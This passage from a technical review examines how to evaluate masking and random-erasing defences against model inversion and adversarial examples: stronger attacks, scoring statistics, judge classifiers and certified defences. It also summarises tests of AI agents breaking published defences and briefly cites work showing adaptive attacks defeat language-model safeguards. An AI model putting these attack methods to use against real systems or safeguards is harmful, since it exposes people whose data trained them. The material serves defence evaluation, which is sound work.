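Tran and colleagues had already established a higher lower bound on leakage with stronger attacks that did not use masks. IF-GMI, which adjusts the generator's inner layers as well as its input, had an attack accuracy of 31.43% on a ResNet-152 trained with squares of up to 80%, three times the result of the adaptive attack. On the VGG16 model, PLG-MI reached 66.60%, compared with 38.53% for the adaptive attack. Without the defence, IF-GMI and PLG-MI reached 97.24% and 97.47% respectively, so MIDRE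 did reduce leakage in these tests. But treating the adaptive attack as the worst case would have greatly underestimated the leakage.

### Reasons to try masks anyway

The adaptive attack was still a sensible idea, because the model had trained only on erased faces and covering part of a generated face makes it look more like the training data. If Tran and colleagues are right about the features, this should help, because it compares an erased candidate with what the model learned from erased photographs. A face that scores well when many different squares are erased must also show the person's identity in several places, so the attack is less likely to end with a meaningless pattern that happens to score well.

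PPA already crops each generated face at random at every step. When Struppek and colleagues removed the random crops, attack accuracy against one network fell slightly, from 93.95% to 92.48%. An attack can therefore still work when the picture changes at every step. Randomness helped much more at the end, when PPA chose which finished faces to keep. Without that selection, attack accuracy was 80.46%.

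However, a square covering up to 80% of the image disturbs it far more than a crop does. If the squares' areas are spread evenly between 10% and 80%, the square hides the centre of the image in about 90% of steps, so the model would respond to the middle of the face in about five steps out of 50. Squares of up to 40% hide the centre in about 77% of steps.

Noise, missing gradients and the changed objective could each explain the lower scores, and the published results can't separate them. Several versions of the attack would help, none of which Tran and colleagues report:

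- Average over many masks at each step. If 16 masks bring the attack back to the level of the ordinary one, noise was probably the main problem.
- Use smaller squares than the developer did, so that the attack keeps more of the face in view.
- Begin with masks and finish without them, so that the last steps optimise the score the real model gives.
- Add the masked loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it.
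- Run the ordinary attack, then use masks only to choose among the finished faces.

None of this would take much computing time. Struppek and colleagues produced 200 faces with PPA in about five minutes on one graphics card. With 16 masks, the attacker runs the target model 16 times per step but the generator only once, so the whole attack should take less than 80 minutes per person.

### A stronger attack without masks

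Smith and colleagues later attacked MIDRE and a range of other models with a modified PPA. They used no masks and kept the same generator, changing only the loss and the learning rate, which sets the step size.

PPA's usual loss replaces cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, a measure from hyperbolic geometry. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw score for the target person $c$ is $p_c - 1$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to that person. This gradient approaches zero as the model becomes confident, so a face that started out badly may stop improving too early. Struppek and colleagues chose the Poincaré distance because its gradient stays large for longer. In their test, going back to cross-entropy cut attack accuracy from 93.95% to 76.02%.

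Smith and colleagues went back to cross-entropy but changed the labels. They took the idea from a defence called NegLS, which Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, had proposed. Ordinary label smoothing tells a network during training to be slightly less than certain, and negative smoothing does the opposite. With $C$ people and a smoothing factor $a$, the label for person $j$ becomes

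$$q_j = (1-a)\,\mathbb{1}[j=c] + \frac{a}{C}.$$

With three people and $a=-0.3$, the label $(1, 0, 0)$ turns into $(1.2, -0.1, -0.1)$. These are no longer probabilities, but the loss $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$ still works, and its gradient with respect to each score is simply

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_j} = p_j - q_j.$$

Smith and colleagues used $a=-0.05$, which makes the target's label about 1.05 with FaceScrub's 530 people. When the model is 99.9% confident, the gradient for the target's score is −0.051, compared with −0.001 for ordinary cross-entropy. The attack therefore still gets a strong signal to make the face more like the target and less like everyone else after the model has become confident.

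The two losses can also push the wrong scores in opposite directions. PPA's Poincaré loss first divides all the scores by the sum of their absolute values, and it is lowest when every wrong score is zero. If the scores are $(10, -5, -5)$, the model is almost completely certain of the first person, but the scaled scores are only $(0.5, -0.25, -0.25)$. The attack can reduce the Poincaré loss by raising the two wrong scores towards zero, which makes the face slightly less distinctive. Negative smoothing lowers those scores further. This may partly explain why the new loss worked so well even on undefended models, though Smith and colleagues didn't test this.

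They also raised the initial learning rate from 0.005 to 0.05 and reduced it after steps 20, 30 and 40 instead of only 30 and 40. A defence may create many poor solutions where an attack taking small steps gets stuck, and larger steps can carry it past them.

### Results for all the defences

Smith and colleagues tested 13 kinds of model on 100 people from each data set. They ran ordinary PPA and two modified versions with the higher learning rate, one using negative smoothing and the other plain cross-entropy. The table gives the results for ResNet-152. The "best" columns show the highest attack accuracy of the three versions, so they can't be lower than the result for ordinary PPA.

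| Model | What the developer does | FaceScrub, ordinary | FaceScrub, best | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Nothing | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| MIDRE | Erases random squares in training | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| NegLS | Trains with negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a hidden trigger pattern for each person | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
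| TL-DMI | Trains only the deeper layers on private photographs | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| MID | Limits what the features reveal about the input | 39.1% | 59.0% | 47.4% | 78.1% |
| BiDO | Penalises dependence between the input and inner layers | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| RoLSS | Removes a shortcut between layers near the output | 47.4% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens that shortcut | 34.3% | 49.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
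| MixUp | Trains on blends of two photographs | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | Trains on adversarial examples | 67.6% | 84.2% | 41.5% | 56.9% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | Trains on larger image changes | 43.0% | 63.2% | 26.6% | 36.4% |
| AT-AT | Trains the model to rely on fragile features | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Attack accuracy rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of model and data set. Even the undefended FaceScrub model leaked more than ordinary PPA could extract, so comparing a defence's new result with the undefended model's old result underestimates the remaining protection.

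NegLS is the clearest example of how a defence can stop an attack without removing the information. In the original tests, it cut attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 94.3% to 14.3%. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting illustrated the effect with three groups of points on a plane. An attack took 763 steps to reach 95% confidence on an ordinary network, but only 53 on one trained with NegLS. The NegLS network was confident almost everywhere, so the attack ended just past the boundary between two groups, far from any training data. With a loss that keeps rewarding further changes, the attack can continue past that point, and its accuracy on the FaceScrub model rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

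The original NegLS experiments came close to revealing this weakness. Smith and colleagues point out that those experiments varied the loss and the learning rate, but never both at once. Plain cross-entropy with the higher learning rate already reached 46.7%. On CelebA, though, the best version gained less than two points against NegLS, so testing the same defence on different data may require a different attack.

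With Trap-MID, the developer trains the model to assign a person's label to any image containing that person's trigger pattern. The developer hopes the attack will take this shortcut and reproduce the pattern instead of the face. Under the modified attack, the defended FaceScrub model leaked more than the undefended model had under ordinary PPA.

For MIDRE, the increase came entirely from the version with negative smoothing. Plain cross-entropy at the higher learning rate had an attack accuracy of 42.1% on FaceScrub, below the ordinary attack's 45.6%. Smith and colleagues didn't run negative smoothing at the old learning rate or the Poincaré loss at the new one, so it is unclear whether changing the loss alone would have been enough. On a second network, DenseNet-169, the highest attack accuracy against MIDRE was 65.1% on FaceScrub and 20.4% on CelebA, up from 42.8% and 15.8%.

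Unmodified IF-GMI was a stronger attack on MIDRE than the modified attack, reaching 77.4% on the FaceScrub model. Adding the negative-smoothing loss and the higher learning rate to IF-GMI lowered its result to 60.0%, and with plain cross-entropy it fell to 30.8%. A change that improves one attack can therefore weaken another, so testers need to tune each attack separately.

### How much protection remains

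Smith and colleagues trained MIDRE only at the milder setting, with squares of up to 40%. Their 70.4% should therefore be compared with the 42.44% that Tran and colleagues measured at that setting, not with the 15.97% and 10.50% for squares of up to 80%. The two groups' results for ordinary attacks at the milder setting agree well, at 45.6% and 42.44% for PPA and 77.4% and 74.50% for IF-GMI. Their CelebA results aren't comparable, because Tran and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on a different network with much smaller images.

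At the milder setting, MIDRE still gives some protection on FaceScrub. The best attack on it identified the right person 77.4% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the best attack on the undefended model. Lower model accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the two models were 94.1% and 94.3% accurate. But someone whose photographs were in the training data probably wouldn't be reassured by a defence that fails for about three reconstructions in four. The attack success rates also depend on the classifier that judges the faces.

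The protection looks stronger on CelebA. The modified attack increased leakage more for the undefended model than for the MIDRE model, so the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the MIDRE model's lower accuracy (75.6%, compared with 84.5% for the undefended model), since less accurate models generally leak less. But the BiDO model, with 74.7% accuracy, leaked twice as much as the MIDRE model.

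The comparison with MixUp also favours random erasing. Both are standard ways to vary training images, and they seemed to protect FaceScrub about equally well against ordinary PPA. The modified attack removed almost all of MixUp's protection, raising attack accuracy to 90.6%, while attack accuracy against MIDRE stayed at 70.4%. At least some of MIDRE's protection therefore seems to come from something harder to undo than a mismatch with PPA's default settings.

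It is unclear what that effect is. Torp and colleagues argue that inversion defences work by making a model rely on features that predict the right answer but mean nothing to a person, which also makes the model easier to fool with adversarial examples. MIDRE doesn't fit this pattern well. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, the MIDRE model was 85.0% accurate on FaceScrub and the undefended model was 85.3% accurate. Smith and colleagues also measured how closely the attack's gradients matched changes that the face generator can make. The scores were 0.140 for MIDRE and 0.144 for the undefended model, so erasing doesn't seem to have made the gradients less usable.

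If robustness to adversarial examples predicts leakage as well as Torp and colleagues believe, a better attack should be able to close most of the remaining gap. If better attacks don't close it, the erased squares have probably kept the model from learning something about the faces.

For squares of up to 80%, the highest attack accuracy on a FaceScrub ResNet-152 is still the 31.43% that Tran and colleagues obtained with IF-GMI. Smith and colleagues' results don't show how much the new loss would add, because its effect varied so much between models. Tran and colleagues also trained a model with both random erasing and negative label smoothing, which reduced the attack accuracy of ordinary PPA to 3.75%. But negative label smoothing alone can stop ordinary PPA while leaving most of the information in the model, so that figure is weak evidence of what an attacker with the new loss could recover.

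## Scoring the attack and deciding when enough has been tried

The same altered images can make a random defence look strong or weak, depending on how the tester counts successes. Suppose a system draws a new mask for every query, and let $p_i$ be the probability that it classifies altered image $i$ correctly. Testers use three different scores:

| Score | How to compute it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
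| Accuracy on one draw | Average of $p_i$ over the images | The attacker gets one attempt |
| Accuracy of an averaged prediction | Share of images that the system gets right when it votes over $n$ draws | The deployed system votes in this way |
| Accuracy over repeated attempts | Average of $p_i^N$ over the images | The attacker needs one success in $N$ attempts |

An image that fools the system on only 5% of draws is a poor attack if the attacker has one attempt. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance that it works at least once is

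$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Two defences with the same one-draw score can have very different scores over repeated attempts. If every image fools the system 5% of the time, accuracy falls from 95% on one draw to 8% over 50. If one image in twenty fools it every time and the others never do, accuracy stays at 95%. The tester has to submit each image many times to find out which case is closer.

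A majority vote over random masks makes an attack image less likely to succeed if it works under fewer than half of the masks, and more likely if it works under more than half. With 21 draws, an image that works under 5% of masks succeeds in about one vote in a billion, while one that works under 60% succeeds in 83% of votes. An attacker therefore needs an image that works under most masks, and the tester should score the attack on the result of the vote.

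### Why randomness helps a persistent attacker

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an attacker who resubmits the same image and checks the label each time. They call the advantage gained by resubmitting the "Nag Factor". If the developer fixes the random draw, expected accuracy on the first attempt stays the same, but resubmitting the image no longer helps the attacker.

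Randomised smoothing is a defence that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on their classifications. In one test, researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less accurate than one that reused the same noise, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

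Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD against random and fixed versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions did equally well once each vote used about five copies. For an energy-based defence, they were nearly identical. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Three patterns were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that most of the protection comes from the denoising.

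The DiffPure result may be due more to a weak attack than to a strong defence. An attacker who knows all three patterns can average over them exactly, so very little remains secret. Switching patterns between steps probably disrupted the attack, and exact gradients later brought DiffPure down to about 42%.

That would fit their other complaint, that randomness makes defences harder to test. Testers have more trouble checking whether the loss is smooth, and randomness weakens black-box attacks, which they use to detect gradient masking. They also often have to build a special attack for each kind of randomness.

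The advice to avoid randomness whenever possible goes a little too far for masks, because an attacker with enough queries can work out a fixed mask, and randomised smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee if the noise is fixed and known. But a fixed version is very useful for testing, and anyone who deploys the random version should report its accuracy over repeated attempts.

### How many images and how many runs

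A measured accuracy $\hat a$ on $M$ images has a 95% confidence interval of roughly

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{M}}.$$

When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion defence, reports an attack that reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83% on 512 images. The best earlier attack had left it at 51.13%, and the accuracy originally reported was 71.29%. With 512 images, the interval is 4.3 points either way. The fall from 71.29% is therefore far too large to be chance, but the five-point drop from 51.13% could partly reflect which images the testers picked.

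The attack was run three times on the same 512 images. Repeating it reduces the error from random masks and starting points, but not the error from the limited number of images. If the results of the runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for their mean is about $\pm 2.5s$ with three runs, $\pm 1.2s$ with five and $\pm 0.7s$ with ten. Five runs are a sensible minimum, and more are needed if the interval is as wide as the difference the tester wants to demonstrate.

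Comparing two attacks is easier if both are run on the same images and we count the images on which only one attack succeeds. If, out of 1,000 images, only the first attack succeeds on 60 and only the second on 30, the first attack's success rate is 3 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 1.9 points either way. With separate sets of images and accuracies near 50%, the interval would be 4.4 points either way and the result would be inconclusive.

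The simplest way to score repeated attempts is to submit every image 50 times and count the images that succeed at least once. Claims about a single image need many more attempts. If an image fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and at that rate there is a 95% chance that at least one of another 50 attempts would succeed. Showing that 50 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing any success takes about 1,420 failures in a row.

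Choosing the best of several candidates also biases the score. Suppose an attacker makes 20 versions of an image that each work half the time, tries each on ten masks and keeps the best. On those ten masks, the winner will appear to work about 79% of the time on average. The tester therefore has to score the winner again on new masks.

Reconstructed pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. An attack that keeps 50 faces for each of 100 people produces 5,000 pictures, which would give an interval of 1.4 points if they were independent. If all 50 faces of a person always succeeded or failed together, the correct interval would be about 10 points. Testers can allow for this by resampling people instead of single pictures when they compute the interval.

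### Reporting the worst case

Each attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, so the headline figure should come from the strongest attack the tester ran. This may be the ordinary attack, which did better than the adaptive one against random erasing.

With adversarial examples, the tester can count an image as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks fools the model on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of the images, with no overlap, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%. In practice, a white-box attacker can find which attack works on each image by testing the altered versions on a private copy of the model.

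For reconstructions, taking the best result for each person across attacks is often unrealistic. An attacker with two candidate faces doesn't have the private photographs, so choosing the better face for them gives them the answer, unless they could choose it themselves using a score that doesn't depend on private data. It is safer to compute each attack's overall accuracy and report the highest.

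### When the judge is a classifier

Attack accuracy in model inversion depends on a second classifier, usually trained on the same private photographs as the target model. This classifier can give false positives, accepting a face that doesn't look like the person, and false negatives, rejecting one that does.

False positives are likely because the attack adjusts a picture until the target model is confident, which can produce a high-scoring picture of the wrong face. Patterns that fool one network often fool another trained on the same data for the same task, so the judge may accept the picture too.

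Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, replaced the judge with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that reads images and text. They showed it a reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. On real photographs, Gemini correctly classified about 94% of matching pairs from FaceScrub and 95% from CelebA as the same person, but it made the same classification for 4% and 8% of mismatched pairs, respectively. They then used Gemini to judge 71,880 reconstructions from 26 combinations of attack, model and data for about $21.

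| Attack and target model | Usual classifier | Gemini | False-positive rate of the usual classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% |
| PPA, ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 86.8% | 30.3% | 85.1% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18, FaceScrub (generator trained on faces in artworks) | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| PLG-MI, VGG16, CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% |

The false-positive rate here is the share of reconstructions the usual classifier accepted among those Gemini rejected. In the PLG-MI test, the classifier accepted 98.5% of the faces that Gemini considered right and 99.5% of those it considered wrong, so the classifier's acceptance did not indicate a better likeness.

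To find out why, Ho and colleagues gave photographs of strangers random names from FaceScrub and ran the usual classifier on them. It accepted 0.94% of these, compared with 90.1% of the failed reconstructions from the first row. They attribute the difference to misleading patterns created by the attack. The comparison shows that the classifier doesn't simply accept any face, but a failed reconstruction may also partly resemble the target, which a random stranger usually doesn't. Strangers chosen to resemble the target would have been a better control.

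The rates also depend on treating Gemini as correct. In the supplement to the 2026 CVPR Findings version of their paper, Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions, 30 from each of ten set-ups, and compared Gemini's judgements with theirs on the 215 where at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the faces that people accepted, but also 22.9% of those that people rejected. A separate table gives this second figure as 15.1%, without explaining the difference, and gives 43.7% for the usual classifier.

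Measured against human judgement, the usual classifier's false-positive rate was about half the rate measured against Gemini's judgement in most of the PPA tests. The mix of attacks differed, and dropping 85 disputed pictures removed the hardest cases. The classifier still made two to three times as many false positives as Gemini, so its false positives are a real problem, though how large a problem is uncertain.

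The choice of judge can change which defence looks best. These are the results for PPA against ResNet-101 models trained on FaceScrub:

| Model | Usual classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| TL-DMI | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| RoLSS | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| RoLSS, trained in two stages | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| NegLS | 16.6% | 10.5% |

By the usual measure, TL-DMI removed more than half of the leakage and beat RoLSS, but with Gemini as the judge, it removed about an eighth and did worse than RoLSS. Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI makes the target model's features less like the usual judge's, so misleading patterns no longer carry over. A defence can therefore lower attack accuracy mainly by reducing false positives. Ho and colleagues didn't test random erasing.

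### The same faces under a second classifier

Smith and colleagues checked the judge in a different way. They saved the faces from ordinary PPA attacks and scored the same pictures with two versions of Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. One had ordinary training. The other had adversarial training, which tends to make a network rely on features that people can see. The table gives attack accuracy for some of the ResNet-152 models:

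| Target model | FaceScrub, usual judge | FaceScrub, robust judge | CelebA, usual judge | CelebA, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 34.3% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 33.1% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

The adversarially trained FaceScrub model seems to leak about half as much as the undefended one when scored by the usual judge, and about twice as much when scored by the robust judge. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct, though they think the usual one misses visible facial structure in pictures from robust models. That is plausible, but the robust judge and the robust target were trained similarly, so they may share weaknesses. Ho and colleagues raise the same objection to the usual judge. Human scores would help resolve the disagreement, but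 Smith and colleagues don't report any.

MIDRE's score on FaceScrub fell, but the undefended model's score fell much further, so the defence's advantage shrank from 37 points to 12. On CelebA both scores rose and the gap stayed at 29 points. The evidence that random erasing protects the model therefore depends heavily on the choice of judge for FaceScrub but not for CelebA, at least with these two judges.

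Changing the judge can change which attack looks strongest. Against the adversarially trained FaceScrub model, the modified attack with negative smoothing beat the one with plain cross-entropy under the usual judge (63.2% to 54.5%) but lost to it under the robust judge (94.2% to 96.0%). Testers should save their reconstructions, score them with at least two judges trained in different ways, and ask people to rate a random sample. Using a multimodal model as one of the judges costs very little.

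### Checks that expose a weak attack

If the defence survives, the tester still needs to check that the attack was strong enough. An adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one. Three more checks are quick to run.

An attack with no limit on how much it may change the image should always succeed. If every pixel may move by half the brightness range, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on identical images, so with ten equally common classes the remaining accuracy should be 10% or less. A higher accuracy means the search is failing. The models that Boytsov and colleagues built to mislead AutoAttack failed this check.

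An evaluator can check a gradient inversion attack by computing its loss at the true private image. If the loss is lower there than at the reconstruction, the search missed a better answer. If it is higher, the attack is minimising the wrong function, and more steps won't help.

More steps should also help until the result levels off. The tester can double the number of steps, then the number of masks per step, and stop when neither helps. In *ADBM*'s test of DiffPure, more steps or draws brought no further gain. However, levelling off shows only that this particular attack has reached its limit. Extra draws didn't help ordinary EOT against the barrage of random transforms either, but a better attack broke the defence.

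Finally, the same attack code should also succeed on an undefended model. Lucas and colleagues combined such a control with an exhaustive search. An image has too many pixels to try every possible change, so they allowed changes in only one to six directions and tried every point on a grid, which has up to 531,441 points for six directions with nine values each. They then ran PGD in the same small space, on an undefended model and on k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that keeps only each layer's largest activations. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found, out of all those that any method found.

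| Model | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

On the undefended model, PGD found every vulnerable image with ten starts. On the defended model, it missed 9% of them even with 20 starts, and 17% when the search covered six directions. The missed images still had adversarial examples, but the defence had made them harder to find by following gradients. Without the undefended model for comparison, finding 91% of the vulnerable images might have looked like normal performance for PGD.

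This check covers at most six of the 3,072 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, so finding nothing proves little. It also requires a defence that gives the same answer each time, which is another reason to build a version with fixed masks.

### How much effort is enough

One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. The tester can reasonably stop when the attack passes all these checks, several attacks that differ in method and not only in settings give similar results, and more computing time no longer changes those results. For a masking defence, the attacks should include at least one that averages over masks, one that recovers or is given the true mask, one that ignores masks, and one that uses no gradients. The tester should also vary the loss and the step size together, because NegLS withstood changes to each of them separately. Listing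 the failed attacks and the computing time spent on each lets other people judge how hard the tester tried.

Part of this work can now be automated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defences on their own. They searched almost all the papers posted on a large preprint server over ten years and found 51 working implementations from 46 papers. Most of the other code they tried no longer ran. They also included 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises. Each agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to alter the images within the usual limits. A defence counted as broken if the agent cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

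The agents worked in four stages: run the model, make it differentiable, take one gradient step, and extend that to a full attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025, the agent completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. It failed at the first stage on some random defences because their outputs changed from run to run and it didn't realise that its code was already correct. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it wrote a substitute gradient that just added up the input pixels.

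In the version published in July 2025, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. These models are now well over a year old, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do. Similarly, in research on language-model safeguards, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks get past existing defences, and *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can design attack algorithms that outperform tuned versions of existing ones.

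In the early 2025 tests, using an agent to attack a defence cost between about $0.50 and $4, so developers have little reason not to try one before they publish. If the agent fails, they need to check how far it got, because an agent that couldn't run the code or find a usable gradient hasn't tested the defence.

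## Masking that holds against a fully informed attacker

Some masking defences have a mathematically proven limit on what any attack can achieve. The limit holds no matter how well the attacker searches, even one who knows the weights, the masking distribution and every step of the procedure. But the proofs cover only certain kinds of change, and the defences usually make the model less accurate.

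### Voting on a few visible pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019) proposed one of the simplest examples in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their system makes many copies of an image, keeps a random $k$ of the $d$ pixels in each, and replaces the rest with a symbol that means "no information". A base classifier trained on such copies labels each one, and the system outputs the most common label.

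Suppose an attacker changes $r$ pixels to any values at all. A copy that keeps none of them is identical to the copy that the same mask would have made from the original image, so it gets the same label. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible masks, and $\binom{d-r}{k}$ of them keep none of the changed pixels. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

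of the votes. If a class has a share $p$ of the votes on the original image, it has at least $p - \Delta$ on the altered one. It still has a majority if $p > 0.5 + \Delta$.

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 of them and the attacker changes five,

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{979 \cdot 978 \cdot 977 \cdot 976 \cdot 975}{1024 \cdot 1023 \cdot 1022 \cdot 1021 \cdot 1020} \approx 0.20.$$

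A class with more than about 70% of the votes still wins whichever of the 9 trillion possible sets of five pixels the attacker changes. Even a unanimous vote protects against at most 15 changed pixels, because with 16 the attacker can influence more than half of the masks. Keeping fewer pixels makes $\Delta$ smaller but gives the base classifier less information.

There are far too many masks to try them all, so the system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 masks to find the leading class and another 10,000 to estimate its share, which avoids the bias of scoring a winner on the masks that selected it. They then replaced the estimate $\hat p$ with a lower confidence bound, which for $n$ masks is roughly

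$$\hat p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

With 7,200 votes out of 10,000, the bound is 71.3%, which is enough to guarantee the label against five changed pixels, but with 72 out of 100 it is only about 65%. The bound has a 5% chance of being too high for any given image, so a few certificates may be wrong. Stricter settings mainly require more computing time. When Levine and Feizi used 100,000 masks and allowed only a 0.1% chance of error, the typical guarantee on two of their data sets stayed the same.

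With sampling, keeping the masks secret also matters a little. If the system reused the same 10,000 masks and the attacker knew them, the attacker could change the five pixels that those masks happen to show most often and influence perhaps 23% of the votes instead of 20%. Drawing new masks for each query prevents this.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for the settings with the best guarantees. The last column is the median number of changed pixels that the guarantee covers, counting misclassified images as having no guarantee.

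| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy with masks | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST model with a method that uses no gradients. The attack had to change 31 pixels to succeed on the median image, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. A better attack might need fewer than 31, but for half of the images no attack can succeed by changing 8 or fewer, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

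Hiding the mask from the classifier makes this kind of defence weaker. A rival method replaced the masked pixels with random values, so the classifier couldn't distinguish them from real ones. Its median guarantee covered changes to 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who changes every pixel slightly, as PGD does, because every mask then keeps some changed pixels and $\Delta$ is 1. It therefore gives no guarantee for Xu and colleagues' vote over blacked-out squares, which they tested against that kind of change.

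For small networks, proving that a few changed pixels are harmless no longer requires masks. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit on how far changing any five pixels could move the scores of an ordinary network. If the limit is too loose to prove safety, the method splits the possible sets of pixels into smaller groups and repeats the calculation. It proved 87.2% of the candidate cases safe for fully connected networks and 85.9% for convolutional ones, taking one to three minutes per case on average. The strongest earlier method proved 42.5% and 61.4%.

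### Patches and text

An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes many adjacent pixels. Masks that keep scattered pixels defend poorly against this. If each copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps 128 random pixels, 97% of the copies include part of a 5×5 patch.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, kept a single vertical band of the image instead. A band four pixels wide also contains 128 pixels, but only 8 of its 32 positions touch a 5×5 patch. The system can try all 32 and count the votes exactly, so it has no sampling error and doesn't rely on secrecy. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from the leading class to another, so a lead of more than 16 votes can't be overturned. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against every possible 5×5 patch, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, with 42×42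 patches, they certified only 13.9%, with 44.6% clean accuracy.

Newer defences hide the patch and keep most of the image. They use a set of masks chosen so that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them. The system looks for a first mask whose label stays the same whichever second mask it adds. Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, some first mask covers it, and the label stays right under every second mask. A wrong label can appear only when the first mask leaves part of the patch visible, and the system rejects that label because some second mask covers the patch and restores the right one.

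*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCURE, a leading defence of this type, on ImageNet. PatchCURE was 81.4% accurate on clean images and certified 53.4% of them against any 32×32 patch, while methods that vote on small parts of the image were about 71% accurate and certified about 41%. But PatchCURE's certificate applies only to the clean image, so someone who receives an image that already has a harmful patch may get the right label but cannot get a certificate for it.

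MRCert closes this gap by testing combinations of up to four masks. In a test with 16×16 patches, it certified 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures that fooled the unprotected classifier, while PatchCURE certified none. The tradeoff is that MRCert certified only 39.5% of clean images against 32×32 patches, compared with PatchCURE's 53.4%.

All of these guarantees depend on correct assumptions about the size and number of patches. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) warns that an earlier defence, PatchGuard, gives no protection against patches slightly larger than the size it was set up for. Neither PatchCURE nor the best voting method in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests could certify any image against two patches of 48×48 pixels.

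Random deletion also works for text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly deletes random words or parts of words, classifies what remains, and takes a vote. Its proof covers an attacker who inserts, deletes or replaces a limited number of these units. Long texts remain understandable after heavier deletion, so the method deletes a larger share of them. The proof still holds if the attacker changes the length and therefore the deletion rate. In one comparison, the median number of altered texts covered by the guarantee was up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with the best earlier method.

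### Masks that depend on the image

Hiding pixels at random wastes information, because some parts of an image matter more than others. A network could choose the mask from the image, but then the attacker could try to manipulate the choice. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) accounted for such manipulation in the robustness proof.

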